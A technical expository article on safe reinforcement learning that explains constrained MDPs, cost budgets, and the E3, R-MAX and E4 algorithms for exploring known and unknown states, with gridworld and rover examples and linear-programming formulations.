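# Safe reinforcement learning with known and unknown states: induced sub-MDPs and the growth of the known region

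## Constrained decision problems, and what it means to be safe while learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Over many steps it learns which actions bring more reward. Mistakes in a computer game are harmless, but a robot, a car or a planetary rover can wreck itself or hurt someone long before it has learned to behave well. Safe reinforcement learning studies how to prevent that.

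After some learning, an agent has good estimates of what its actions do in some states and poor estimates, or none, in others. One approach is to treat the well-understood states as one decision problem and the rest as another, follow different rules in each, and enlarge the well-understood part by exploring carefully beyond it. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) builds an algorithm on this division. Other researchers grow a region of states, or a set of policies, that they can certify as safe. The guarantee this provides depends on the definition of "safe", which varies across the literature.

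### Rewards, costs and a budget

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ as a result. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, while a stochastic policy chooses randomly according to probabilities it assigns to the actions in each state.

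Comparing policies requires a single number for a stream of rewards that may never end. The usual device is discounting: a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of policy π from state s is then the expected discounted total

V_π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

where E averages over the randomness of the transitions and of the policy. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

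A constrained MDP, or CMDP, adds a second signal, the cost c(s, a), and a budget d. The expected discounted cost has the same form as the value,

C_π(s) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ],

and the task is to find the policy with the highest V_π(s) among those with C_π(s) ≤ d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular, largely because methods for handling value carry over to cost. They apply the budget from the start of an episode, after which the agent begins afresh. Bossens and Bishop apply it from whatever state the agent happens to occupy, since their agent has one life and no resets.

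Bossens and Bishop's example is a 10 by 10 gridworld, with cell (1,1) in the south-west corner and (10,10) in the north-east. Each cell is a state, and the agent can move one cell north, west, south or east, or stay where it is. One action in twenty fails at random. Moving into an outer wall leaves the agent in place and costs 1, and nothing else has a cost. The discount factor is 0.99 and the budget is 10. Pushing against a wall for ever would therefore cost 100. Ten hits in a row and then no more would cost about 9.6, while an eleventh would bring the total to about 10.5, which is over the budget. This limit fits the danger they describe, which is damage from repeated blows in quick succession. The best policy in their example circles the edge of the grid without hitting the wall. Even if every failed action on that circuit ended in a collision, the expected cost would be 0.05 × 100 = 5,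 half the budget.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but this is no longer guaranteed when there is a budget. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) has a two-state example, with γ = 0 so that only the first step matters. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and receive nothing, or move right and receive a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1. An agent that starts on the right receives a reward of 1 and a credit of 1. The constraint is that the average credit must be at least as large as the average penalty.

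Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 2/3. If it always moves, the average balance is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, which violates the constraint. If it never moves, it satisfies the constraint and earns an average reward of 1/3. If it moves half the time, the average balance is exactly zero and the average reward doubles to 2/3. The deterministic policies here either violate the constraint or satisfy it with slack, but a mixture of them can meet it exactly.

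An optimal policy needs very little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

Subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and solving the result as an ordinary MDP can fail to solve a CMDP, as the blog post explains. The merged problem always has a deterministic solution, but in some CMDPs no deterministic policy is optimal. With the right multiplier, the optimal mixture for such a CMDP does solve the merged problem, but so do infinitely many other policies, and the merged problem gives no basis for choosing the mixture over them.

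A policy that chooses actions at random can be hard to defend in practice. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Linear programming finds the best stochastic policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact algorithm is known. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the best deterministic policy as closely as desired.

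### Safe at the end, or safe all along

A budget separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't specify when the agent must start following an acceptable one. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) places earlier work on constrained MDPs among the methods meant to ensure safety only in deployment, after training. That may be enough for an agent trained in a simulator, but an agent that learns on the real machine also needs to be safe during training.

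Some methods take a middle course and limit the total constraint violation during learning. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that plays K episodes of fixed length and may violate its constraints, provided the sum of the violations grows more slowly than K. The strength of this guarantee depends on how the violations are summed. Suppose an agent exceeds its limit by 5 in every odd episode and stays 5 below it in every even one. After 200 episodes the signed sum is zero, yet the agent has exceeded the limit 100 times, by 500 in total. Efroni and colleagues prove the stricter bound, in which staying below the limit in one episode does not offset exceeding it in another, for two algorithms based on linear programming. For two computationally simpler algorithms, they could prove only a bound on the signed sum. Even the stricter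 bound grows roughly as the square root of K, so the average violation per episode approaches zero but the total may keep rising.

Bossens and Bishop use a stronger criterion, which treats the whole learning process, including its changes of policy, as one long policy. They prove that with high probability its expected cost stays within d at every moment. Roderick and colleagues require that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action on an infinite trajectory, which is a different and in some respects stricter standard. They warn against confusing this with a high probability of safety at each step. If every step carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of disaster within a thousand steps is about 63 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of steps grows.

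### Budget, threshold and return

The budget test applies to the average cost over possible futures. A gridworld agent that avoids the walls in nineteen runs out of twenty, and pushes against one forever in the twentieth, has an expected cost of 5 and passes. Bossens and Bishop note that the cost of a single path can exceed the budget d even when the expected cost does not, which they consider dangerous but usually not catastrophic. They suggest that users who want protection on individual paths lower the budget by three standard deviations of the path cost. At most about one path in a thousand then exceeds the original budget if the costs are normally distributed, or one in ten if the distribution is unknown.

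*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives every state a safety value, unknown at the outset, and requires each state the agent visits to have a value of at least h. Safe visits elsewhere cannot make up for one unsafe visit. A budget on expected cost can approximate this rule. If each visit to a forbidden state costs 1, all other visits cost 0 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the expected number of forbidden visits. That number is never smaller than the probability of making at least one, so a budget of 0.01 keeps that probability to at most 1 per cent. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the two kinds of constraint.

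The return test concerns how likely the agent is to get back rather than become stuck. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give the example of a skier who avoids a slope because the valley below has no lift. They consider a policy safe at level δ if, when the agent is ordered home at a random moment, some return policy brings it back with probability at least δ. They do not require certainty, because most real systems have some small chance of a fatal run of bad luck. It is also not enough for a way back to exist. Suppose the agent believes two maps are equally likely, and the way home from a certain state is the upper road on one and the lower road on the other. Moldovan and Abbeel count the trip there as unsafe, because the agent cannot tell which road to take.

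A rover example shows how the tests can give different results. The rover starts at a base surrounded by three kinds of ground, with γ = 0.99 and a cost budget of 10. A steep slope is below the safety threshold and has a cost of 1 per step. A gravel track is above the threshold and has a cost of 0.2 per step from wear. A level hollow has no cost, but the rover cannot climb out of it.

- If the rover crosses the slope once and goes home for good, it spends at most 1 and can always return, but it has broken the threshold.
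- If it drives into the hollow and stays there, it spends nothing and stands on good ground, but it will never get back.
- If it circles on the gravel for ever, every step is above the threshold and the base is always within reach, yet the cost comes to about 20, twice the budget.

The gravel example also shows that a list of permitted states cannot capture every kind of safety, because a state may be harmless to visit once but ruinous to keep visiting forever. Moldovan and Abbeel make the same point with a different counterexample. Turchetta et al. and Roderick et al. combine the threshold test with the return test. Roderick et al. do so because danger can be delayed. For example, a tightrope walker who has lost their balance is still unharmed but can no longer avoid a fall.

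### Known states and safe states

Whether a state is known is separate from whether it is safe. A state is known when the agent has tried every action there often enough for its estimates to be accurate, and unknown otherwise. The gridworld agent begins with nine known cells, (1,1) to (9,1), all against the south wall. Its accurate estimates for these cells include the cost of 1 for pushing south into the wall. Most of the unknown cells are the 64 interior ones, where no single move hits a wall or incurs that cost.

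Under this definition, a cell at the edge becomes known only after the agent has tried every action in it many times, including the move into the wall. With a budget, the agent can spread these collisions out over time. If hitting the wall were forbidden entirely, no edge cell could ever become known in this sense, and a method would need some way to judge an action without taking it.

### Why nothing comes from nothing

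When the agent first visits (10,1), the corner just past the known row, it has never tried any action there. Its records are consistent with a wall, more floor, or a pit to the east, so any learning rule that relies only on those records must behave identically in all three cases. If the agent tries moving east, it falls into the pit in one of them, but if it never tries, it never learns whether something valuable lies that way.

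*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces this to a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. The paper groups the known ways around this problem by whether they assume that the agent can recover from every error, can ask for help, or has prior knowledge. Recovery is the most common assumption in learning theory and the least suited to machines that break. Researchers can also assume it without noticing, through the way they score the agent. If the score compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present state, an agent already in Hell counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

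In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that even with a mentor to ask, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the mentor's policy is unrestricted. They also observe that the CMDP algorithms closest to their problem satisfy initially unknown constraints, but start from a policy known to be safe by some margin and rely on periodic resets and observable costs.

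Methods that explore alone in a world without resets must rely on prior knowledge to stay safe. This knowledge can include a safe seed, meaning states or a policy known to be safe at the start; smoothness, so that neighbouring states have similar safety values; a measure of similarity between states that may lie far apart; and bounds on the dynamics, which limit where an untried action can lead. Turchetta and colleagues need only one safe state as the seed, provided it has an action that leads back to itself, such as "stay" in the gridworld. With that seed alone, the agent can stay safe by never moving, but it needs one of the other kinds of knowledge to go any further safely.

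## E3: known states, unknown states and exploration without safety limits

For most of the 1990s, the guarantees for learning in a general MDP held only in the limit of infinite time. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, converges to the optimal values if the agent visits every state infinitely often. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes and no method for visiting every state. Kearns and Singh (2002) supplied both in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm, Explicit Explore or Exploit (E3), finds a near-optimal policy with high probability, and the number of actions it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the other parameters of the problem. The agent cannot reset the environment, but it has no costs or budget, so it can try anything.

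Even an agent with a perfect map needs time to collect its reward, so the bound has to depend on how far ahead rewards matter. With discounting, this is the horizon time

T = (1/(1 − γ)) · ln( R_max / (ε(1 − γ)) ),

where R_max is the largest reward per step and ε is the error the user will accept. Take γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 0.5 and ε = 1. The largest possible return, G, is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and T is about 392. Everything that happens after step 392 is worth less than 1 in total, so the agent can plan 392 steps at a time and ignore the rest.

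### The loop

E3 starts with an empty set K of known states and repeats the following steps.

1. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there, breaking ties at random. It records the reward and the next state. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering.
2. After m visits to a state, the agent adds it to K and never wanders there again.
3. On reaching a known state, the agent builds a model of K from its records and computes two T-step plans. One earns as much reward as possible inside K, and the other is designed to get out of K.
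4. If the reward-earning plan is close enough to the best return possible anywhere, the agent exploits. If not, it follows the exploration plan for up to T steps and goes back to balanced wandering as soon as it meets an unknown state.

Balanced wandering tries each action in a state about equally often. With five actions, m visits to a state give each action about m/5 tries, so the algorithm has data on every action there when the state enters K. In the theory, m is a polynomial in the other parameters.

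Kearns and Singh call the model in step 3 the known-state MDP. It contains the states in K and one extra terminal state, s₀, which stands for all the other states. Transitions between known states keep their probabilities. Every transition from a known state to an unknown one leads to s₀ instead, where the agent stays forever and receives no reward. In the gridworld with nine known cells along the south wall, the known-state MDP has ten states. A successful move north from any of the nine cells leads to s₀, and so does a successful move east from (9,1).

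Because rewards are never negative and s₀ gives zero reward, a policy's return in the real environment is at least as high as its return in the known-state MDP. However, the agent has only an estimate of the known-state MDP, built from its own records.

### Why an accurate model gives accurate values

By Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma, every policy has nearly the same T-step return in the model as in reality if every estimated transition probability and mean reward is within some small α of its true value. The required α shrinks as T grows, because small errors at each step accumulate over the T steps.

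Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, give a short proof for average reward per step. They replace the true environment's transitions with the estimated ones, one step at a time from the first, until all T steps follow the model. Each replacement changes the probability of each of the N possible next states by at most α, so the total change in the probabilities of all T-step paths is at most Nα. After T replacements, the total change is at most TNα, and the average reward has changed by at most TNα · R_max. An α of ε/(N · T · R_max) therefore keeps the error within ε. Kearns and Singh's proof handles very rare transitions separately and needs a much smaller α, proportional to the square of ε/(NTG), but this is still polynomial.

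With discounting, the errors can add up to a surprising amount. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out exactly how much. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model has them exactly right, and that at each step it sends a share η of the probability to the wrong next states. The usual bound on the error in value is γη/(1 − γ)². This is too pessimistic for large η, because it lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there was. Lobel and Parr prove the bound

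1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − η))

and show that no smaller one is possible. Their example has an agent that in reality stays for ever in a state paying 1, while in the model it leaks with probability η per step into a state paying 0 for ever.

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step, the value can be off by about 50, while the older bound gives 99. At 5 per cent, the exact bound is 83 and the older bound is 495, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 100. For very accurate models the two bounds almost coincide, so the exact bound does little to relax the accuracy E3 needs. To keep the error near 1, the model may misplace only about one part in ten thousand per step.

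### The explore-or-exploit lemma

An accurate model of K is of little use if the best rewards are outside K. Kearns and Singh prove that, from any known state, either some policy that earns its reward inside K is nearly optimal, or some policy has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state within T steps.

The proof takes the optimal T-step policy for the whole environment, which the agent doesn't know, and sorts the paths it might follow. Let q stand for the paths that stay in K throughout, and r for the paths that leave K at some point. If V(q) and V(r) are the returns along these paths, the optimal value from state s is

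V*(s) = Σ Pr(q) V(q) + Σ Pr(r) V(r).

The paths q have the same probabilities and rewards in the known-state MDP as in the real environment, so the optimal policy earns at least the first sum in the known-state MDP. No path returns more than G, so the second sum is at most G times the probability of leaving K.

If the optimal policy leaves K with probability at most ε/G, the second sum is at most ε, so ignoring the paths that leave K loses at most ε. The optimal policy therefore earns at least V*(s) − ε in the known-state MDP, and the agent's reward-earning plan, which is optimal in that MDP, earns at least as much. If the optimal policy leaves K with probability greater than ε/G, the agent can find a policy at least as likely to leave by ignoring reward and planning only to escape from K.

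With G = 50 and ε = 1, the threshold for the probability of leaving K is 1/50. If the optimal policy leaves K once in a hundred runs, those runs contribute at most 50/100 = 0.5 to its value, so the agent can come within 0.5 of the optimum without leaving K. If the optimal policy leaves K once in ten runs, those runs may contribute up to 5, which is more than the allowed loss of 1, but an exploration attempt will then succeed at least one time in ten. In the worst case, an attempt succeeds with probability just above 1/50. The chance that every attempt fails is then about 36 per cent for fifty attempts and less than 2 per cent for two hundred.

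In practice the agent plans in the estimated model, whose inaccuracies account for part of the permitted error. Kearns and Singh therefore use ε/2 in the exploitation test, so an exploration attempt succeeds with probability at least ε/(2G), or 1/100 in the example.

The agent finds both plans by value iteration, which works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state given what follows. For the exploration plan, it keeps the model's transitions but moves all the reward to s₀, so a plan has a high return only if it reaches s₀ early and reliably. The agent computes both plans from stored records, without acting in the real environment.

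Step 4 of the loop compares the reward-earning plan with the best possible return, which the agent would not normally know. Kearns and Singh avoid this comparison by having the agent consider exploration first. The agent computes its chance of reaching s₀ and explores if that chance is at least ε/(2G). Otherwise it exploits, and the lemma guarantees that exploitation is then nearly optimal. The drawback is that the agent visits every state it can reach in reasonable time before it exploits at all. For practical use, they suggest that the agent instead explore with a probability that falls over time, for instance as 1/t after t actions.

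### Counting to the end

The polynomial bound rests on the pigeonhole principle. Suppose there are three unknown states and a state becomes known after ten visits. After 27 steps of balanced wandering, the agent may have visited each state nine times, so that none is known, but the 28th step must be the tenth visit to one of them. With N unknown states and a threshold of m visits, N(m − 1) + 1 steps of balanced wandering always produce at least one known state, and after Nm steps every state is known. The steps need not be consecutive, since the agent keeps its visit counts while it is in known states.

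Everything else the discounted version does before it stops is an exploration attempt. Each attempt lasts at most T steps and succeeds with probability at least ε/(2G), and each success adds at least one step of balanced wandering. Even if the agent has to learn every state, it needs only Nm successes. Kearns and Singh show that a number of attempts of the order of

(G/ε) · N · log(N/δ) · m

is enough to get them with high probability, where δ is the permitted chance that the whole procedure fails. Multiplying by T gives the number of actions. The agent may finish much sooner, because it can stop exploring once K contains a near-optimal policy, however much of the environment remains unknown.

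Kearns and Singh ran no experiments. They describe their bounds as far too large to establish practical relevance and say they made no serious attempt to reduce them. They did show that learning time need not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### R-MAX: one plan instead of two

Brafman and Tennenholtz get the same effect without an explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. Their algorithm, R-MAX, also adds a fictitious state to its model, but this state gives the maximum reward R_max at every step. Every insufficiently tried action also gives R_max and leads to this state. The agent computes a single plan that maximises reward in this model. As it learns what an action does, it replaces the optimistic entry for that action with the observed one. R-MAX marks individual actions in a state as known, so it does not need balanced wandering to even out the counts.

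Suppose R_max is 1, the agent plans 100 steps ahead, and it knows a loop that gives a reward of 0.8 per step. An unopened door is five steps away, with no reward on the way. In the model, walking to the door yields 95 steps at the maximum reward, an average of 0.95, so the agent goes there. If it finds a cupboard with no reward, it corrects the model after enough tries and returns to the loop. If the loop had given 0.97 per step, the agent would never have opened the door, and it would have lost nothing within its planning horizon, since even the best possible discovery would have averaged only 0.95.

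The proof follows the same argument as the one for E3. The model's rewards are never lower than the true ones, so the return of its best plan in the model is at least the true optimal return. Paths that avoid unknown actions have the same average reward in the model and in reality, and for other paths the two differ by at most R_max. If the plan reaches an unknown action with probability p, its real return is therefore at most p · R_max below its return in the model. If p is less than α/R_max, the agent is already within α of the optimum, and otherwise it has at least an α/R_max chance of learning something new.

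R-MAX makes the choice between exploration and exploitation implicit because Brafman and Tennenholtz designed it for two-player games as well as MDPs. In a game, an agent cannot simply decide to explore, because its opponent may block the way to unknown states. An agent using R-MAX either reaches unknown states and learns about them, or stays in states that its model describes correctly and receives about the reward the model predicted. Like Kearns and Singh, Brafman and Tennenholtz published their proofs without experiments. They wrote that they had little intuition about how well R-MAX would do in practice.

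### From counts to disagreement

Counting visits works only if the agent returns to the same states. A robot that sees the world through a camera may never receive the same image twice, so under E3's definition every state would remain unknown. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) replaces the counts with disagreement between models. The agent keeps a set of models that all fit its experience and looks for a policy for which two of them make very different predictions. At least one of those models must be wrong, so following the policy produces data that can rule it out. When no policy produces much disagreement, the agent picks any remaining model and exploits it.

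Henaff proved that the number of trajectories this takes does not depend on the number of states. It is polynomial in the episode length, the number of actions and a measure of how many independent ways the models can be wrong. The proof assumes that the true model is in the initial set and that the agent can plan perfectly. Going through all the candidate models is usually infeasible, so the practical version, Neural-E3, trains a small ensemble of neural networks instead (four to eight in the experiments). It can fail if all the networks make the same mistake about a region the agent has never visited.

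One of Henaff's tests, the "combination lock", has up to 20 levels. At each level, two of the four actions lead to a dead state from which the agent cannot recover. The high reward comes only at the end, and on the longest lock an agent that acts at random reaches it about once in a million episodes. Neural-E3 found the optimal reward in most of its five runs at every length. A deep Q-network (DQN), the standard neural version of Q-learning, also did well but often needed more episodes. In a harder variant, the agent received a small reward for entering a dead state and a small penalty for staying alive. On the longer locks in this variant, only Neural-E3 reached the optimal reward.

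Henaff also tested mazes that changed with every episode. The DQN learned to solve 5 by 5 mazes after many episodes but made no meaningful progress on larger ones. A model-based agent that explored at random kept up with Neural-E3 on the small mazes but fell further behind as the mazes grew. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine must build momentum to climb a hill, Neural-E3 solved the task in under 300 episodes, while the DQN needed about 1,200. The advantage was smaller in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm.

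These results support the idea of seeking out what the models cannot yet predict, but they are a weaker test of E3's explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. Henaff set the length of the exploration phase by hand, because this was easier than tuning the threshold for switching to exploitation. On the combination lock and the two control tasks, a DQN trained on the exploration data produced the final policy. Every episode also ended in a reset, so an agent that entered a dead state lost only the rest of that episode. On the longest lock, Neural-E3 had 1,500 episodes to explore.

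### When unknown states can do harm

Without resets, the same behaviour is dangerous. E3's exploration plan maximises the agent's chance of leaving the known states, and R-MAX assigns the highest possible reward to doing so. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists R-MAX among the common exploration methods that make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. It adds that following a coherent exploration plan over many steps could do more harm than acting randomly. E3's T-step exploration policies are plans of this kind. For example, a robot planning to reach unvisited ground can go straight to a cliff edge that it might take a long time to find by moving randomly.

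Balanced wandering adds to the danger because the agent must keep trying even harmful actions. In the 10 by 10 gridworld, 40 combinations of a cell and a move hit the outer wall, and ten of them belong to the nine cells the agent already knows. To learn the whole grid, E3 must try each of the other 30 about m/5 times, which causes roughly 6m collisions. The algorithm does not space these collisions out to stay within a budget.

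Now suppose there is a pit east of (10,1) with no way out. Balanced wandering will eventually send the agent into it. The pit is an unknown state, so the agent tries every action there until the state has m visits and becomes known. The agent then computes that its chance of reaching an unknown state is zero, switches to exploitation, and outputs a policy that is near-optimal starting from the pit.

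This outcome satisfies the theorem. In the discounted case, an agent cannot make up for what Kearns and Singh call "youthful mistakes", because later rewards count for less, so they require only that the agent end up with a policy that is near-optimal from the state it is then in. Plaut and colleagues point out that this way of scoring counts an agent in Hell as a success. The average-reward guarantees have a similar gap. If some states cannot be reached from others, both E3 and R-MAX are measured against the value a policy achieves from its worst starting state, which here is the pit. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that their results are mainly interesting when every state can be reached from every other.

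Moldovan and Abbeel simulated exploration where this condition fails. In their gridworlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. An explorer adapted from R-MAX headed for the squares that would reveal the most new terrain and got stuck before it had seen the whole map. On randomly generated grids, explorers that had to preserve a way back uncovered more of the terrain than explorers without that requirement.

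They found the same pattern on a model of a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using a simulated rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Over 15,000 steps, the unrestricted explorer soon became trapped in a crater and reduced the uncertainty of its height map by 3,214 units of entropy. With a required return probability of 0.98, the reduction was 7,680, and with 0.70 it was 35,975. These figures come from one stretch of terrain, but they show that a safety constraint need not slow learning. Where mistakes are permanent, an explorer that ignores them may do more damage and also learn less.

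The difficulty goes beyond these two algorithms. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in any computable environment eventually ends up destroyed or incapacitated, if its destruction always remains possible. This happens because such an agent has to keep trying everything. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, traces the problem to optimism, which makes sense only if later gains can offset early mistakes. When they cannot, he argues, an agent without enough evidence should prefer inaction to risk.

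E3's division into known and unknown states does not depend on this optimism, and Bossens and Bishop keep the division in E4. They note that E3 lacks a way to respect cost limits and a way to return from unknown states to known ones. Costs need separate treatment because an assumption that is cautious for reward can be unsafe for cost. Assigning zero reward to the terminal state gives a cautious estimate of the agent's reward, but assigning it zero cost would ignore any danger in the unknown states.

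## E4 in the known states: exploring and exploiting within a cost budget

E4 keeps E3's division of the states and adds a cost budget. Bossens and Bishop released it as a preprint in 2021, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2022. The agent starts in a known state, so E4, unlike E3, needs some known states before learning begins. For up to T steps, the agent follows either an exploitation policy, which earns reward within K, or an exploration policy, which tries to reach U. Once in U, it performs balanced wandering until the budget is at risk, and an escape policy then takes it back to K. It spends another T steps in K at low cost before choosing again.

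The agent computes the exploration and exploitation policies from its model of K alone. That was enough in E3, where only reward mattered, but with a cost budget the agent also has to allow for costs that this model leaves out.

### Two problems on the known states

Both policies come from M_K, the induced CMDP on K, which is E3's known-state MDP with costs added. The terminal state s₀ again represents all states outside K, so P(s₀ | s, a) is the sum of P(s′ | s, a) over all states s′ outside K. Each action in K always yields its mean reward r(s, a) and mean cost c(s, a). The episode ends in s₀, with zero reward and zero cost.

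Using mean rewards and costs in M_K leaves every policy's value and expected cost unchanged, since both are averages. Suppose a push into the gridworld's south wall hits it 19 times in 20, at a cost of 1, and otherwise does nothing, at a cost of 0. In M_K, every push has a cost of 0.95.

As in E3, the exploitation problem keeps the true rewards, while the exploration problem gives the maximum reward r_max for reaching s₀ and no reward inside K. Both problems have the same costs and the same limit on expected cost, so the agent cannot exceed that limit to leave K faster.

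Discounting can make an exploring agent prefer a chance of leaving the known states soon over a certain exit later. With γ = 0.99, a certain exit after 100 steps is worth 0.37 r_max, while a single 40 per cent chance of leaving after five steps is worth 0.38 r_max. E4's guarantee concerns the probability of leaving within T steps, so an implementation that follows the theory closely would maximise that probability directly.

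Ideally, the agent exploits as soon as the value of its exploitation policy is within ε of the best possible value. The best possible value is unknown to the agent, so Bossens and Bishop suggest exploring first, as Kearns and Singh proposed for E3.

### What costs add to the lemmas

An expected cost has the same mathematical form as a value, so much of E3's theory carries over. The formula for the horizon time T is the same, except that the larger of r_max and the maximum cost c_max replaces the maximum reward. In Bossens and Bishop's numerical example, γ is 0.98, c_max is 1 and ε is 1. If rewards are also at most 1, T is 196.

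E4's constrained simulation lemma extends E3's to costs. If the estimated mean costs are also within α of the truth, every policy's expected return and expected cost in the model are within ε of their true values. The required α is still inversely proportional to the square of G, but G is now the larger of the highest possible return and the highest possible total cost. If the highest total cost is ten times the highest return, α must be a hundred times smaller than it would be for rewards alone.

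Lobel and Parr's exact bound on the effect of wrong transitions also applies to costs. With γ = 0.98 and costs of at most 1, the model can misplace only about 0.04% of the probability at each step if the error in expected cost must stay below 1.

With a cost budget d, the explore-or-exploit lemma needs an extra step. Its proof takes the best policy for the whole environment, now limited to policies whose expected cost is at most d, and evaluates it in M_K. The extra step is to show that this policy's expected cost in M_K is also at most d. Otherwise the agent could not use it there and the proof would fail.

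This cannot happen, because costs are never negative. A path that leaves K has the same costs in M_K as in reality up to the exit, and none afterwards, so its total cost in M_K is no higher than in reality. The best constrained policy therefore stays within the budget in M_K, and the rest of E3's argument applies, with the best constrained T-step value as the benchmark. The lemma yields a policy for either exploiting or exploring, and in both cases the policy's cost in M_K is at most d.

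The result would fail if costs could be negative. Suppose a trip incurs a cost of 30 inside K and then a cost of −10 outside. Its true cost is 20, which is within a budget of 25, but its cost in M_K is 30, so the agent has to rule it out.

### Costs beyond the edge of K

Cutting paths short is harmless for reward but dangerous for cost, because a policy with a low cost in M_K may have a very high cost in reality. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 2 inside K and 30 outside has a cost of 2 in M_K but 32 in reality. In the gridworld, the agent can leave (9,1) by a successful move east at no cost, and M_K does not include the two walls around the next cell.

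The obvious remedy of giving s₀ a large cost would undermine the explore-or-exploit lemma. If the true cost outside K is small, the best constrained policy could exceed the budget in M_K, and the agent would wrongly exclude it.

Bossens and Bishop leave the terminal cost at zero and divide the budget instead. They limit the cost inside K to a smaller amount, d″, and reserve the rest for the time in U and the return to K. In their example, d is 25 and d″ is 12. The smaller limit unnecessarily restricts policies that never leave K, since they don't need the reserve.

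### The tightened budget

Even d″ is too generous as a limit for planning, because the agent cannot observe the expected cost C(s | M_K) directly. It can only simulate T steps in its estimate of M_K. The simulated cost, Ĉ(s, T), can be too low for two reasons: errors in the model may hide a cost of up to ε, and the steps after T may add up to ε more. If Ĉ(s) is the cost in the estimated model without a time limit, then with probability at least 1 − δ

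C(s | M_K) ≤ Ĉ(s) + ε ≤ Ĉ(s, T) + 2ε.

To keep the left-hand side within d″, the agent accepts only policies with a simulated cost of at most

l = d″ − 2ε.

With d″ = 12 and ε = 1, the simulated cost must be at most 10.

This test also rejects some safe policies. Model errors can raise the simulated cost above the true cost by up to ε. Stopping after T steps can only lower the simulated cost, so it doesn't add a second ε. So only policies with a true cost of at most l − ε = 9 are sure to pass. For a true cost between 9 and 12, the result depends on the errors. A policy with a true cost of 11 might have a simulated cost of 9.5 and pass, or 11.5 and fail.

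The agent also needs at least one policy that passes, so Bossens and Bishop assume that some policy has a T-step cost of at most l − ε from wherever the agent is. The same difficulty arises in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), which tightens several constraints at once. If the margins are too large, there may be no policy that satisfies every constraint, so the method has to determine how much slack the constraints leave.

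### Planning as a linear program

Bossens and Bishop discuss several ways to solve the two planning problems. The simplest to write down is linear programming, which they base on Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998). Their version does not account for uncertainty about transitions, but this matters little in K, because the model there is accurate and the tightened budget covers the remaining error.

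Instead of searching over policies, the agent searches over visit frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the share of discounted time it spends taking action a in state s:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

For an agent that starts in state s̄ and has estimates P̂, r̂ and ĉ, the complete program for exploitation is as follows, where all sums are over known states and their actions.

Maximise Σ x(s, a) r̂(s, a), subject to

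1. Σ_a x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · 1[s′ = s̄] + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), for every s′ in K;
2. Σ x(s, a) ĉ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · l;
3. x(s, a) ≥ 0.

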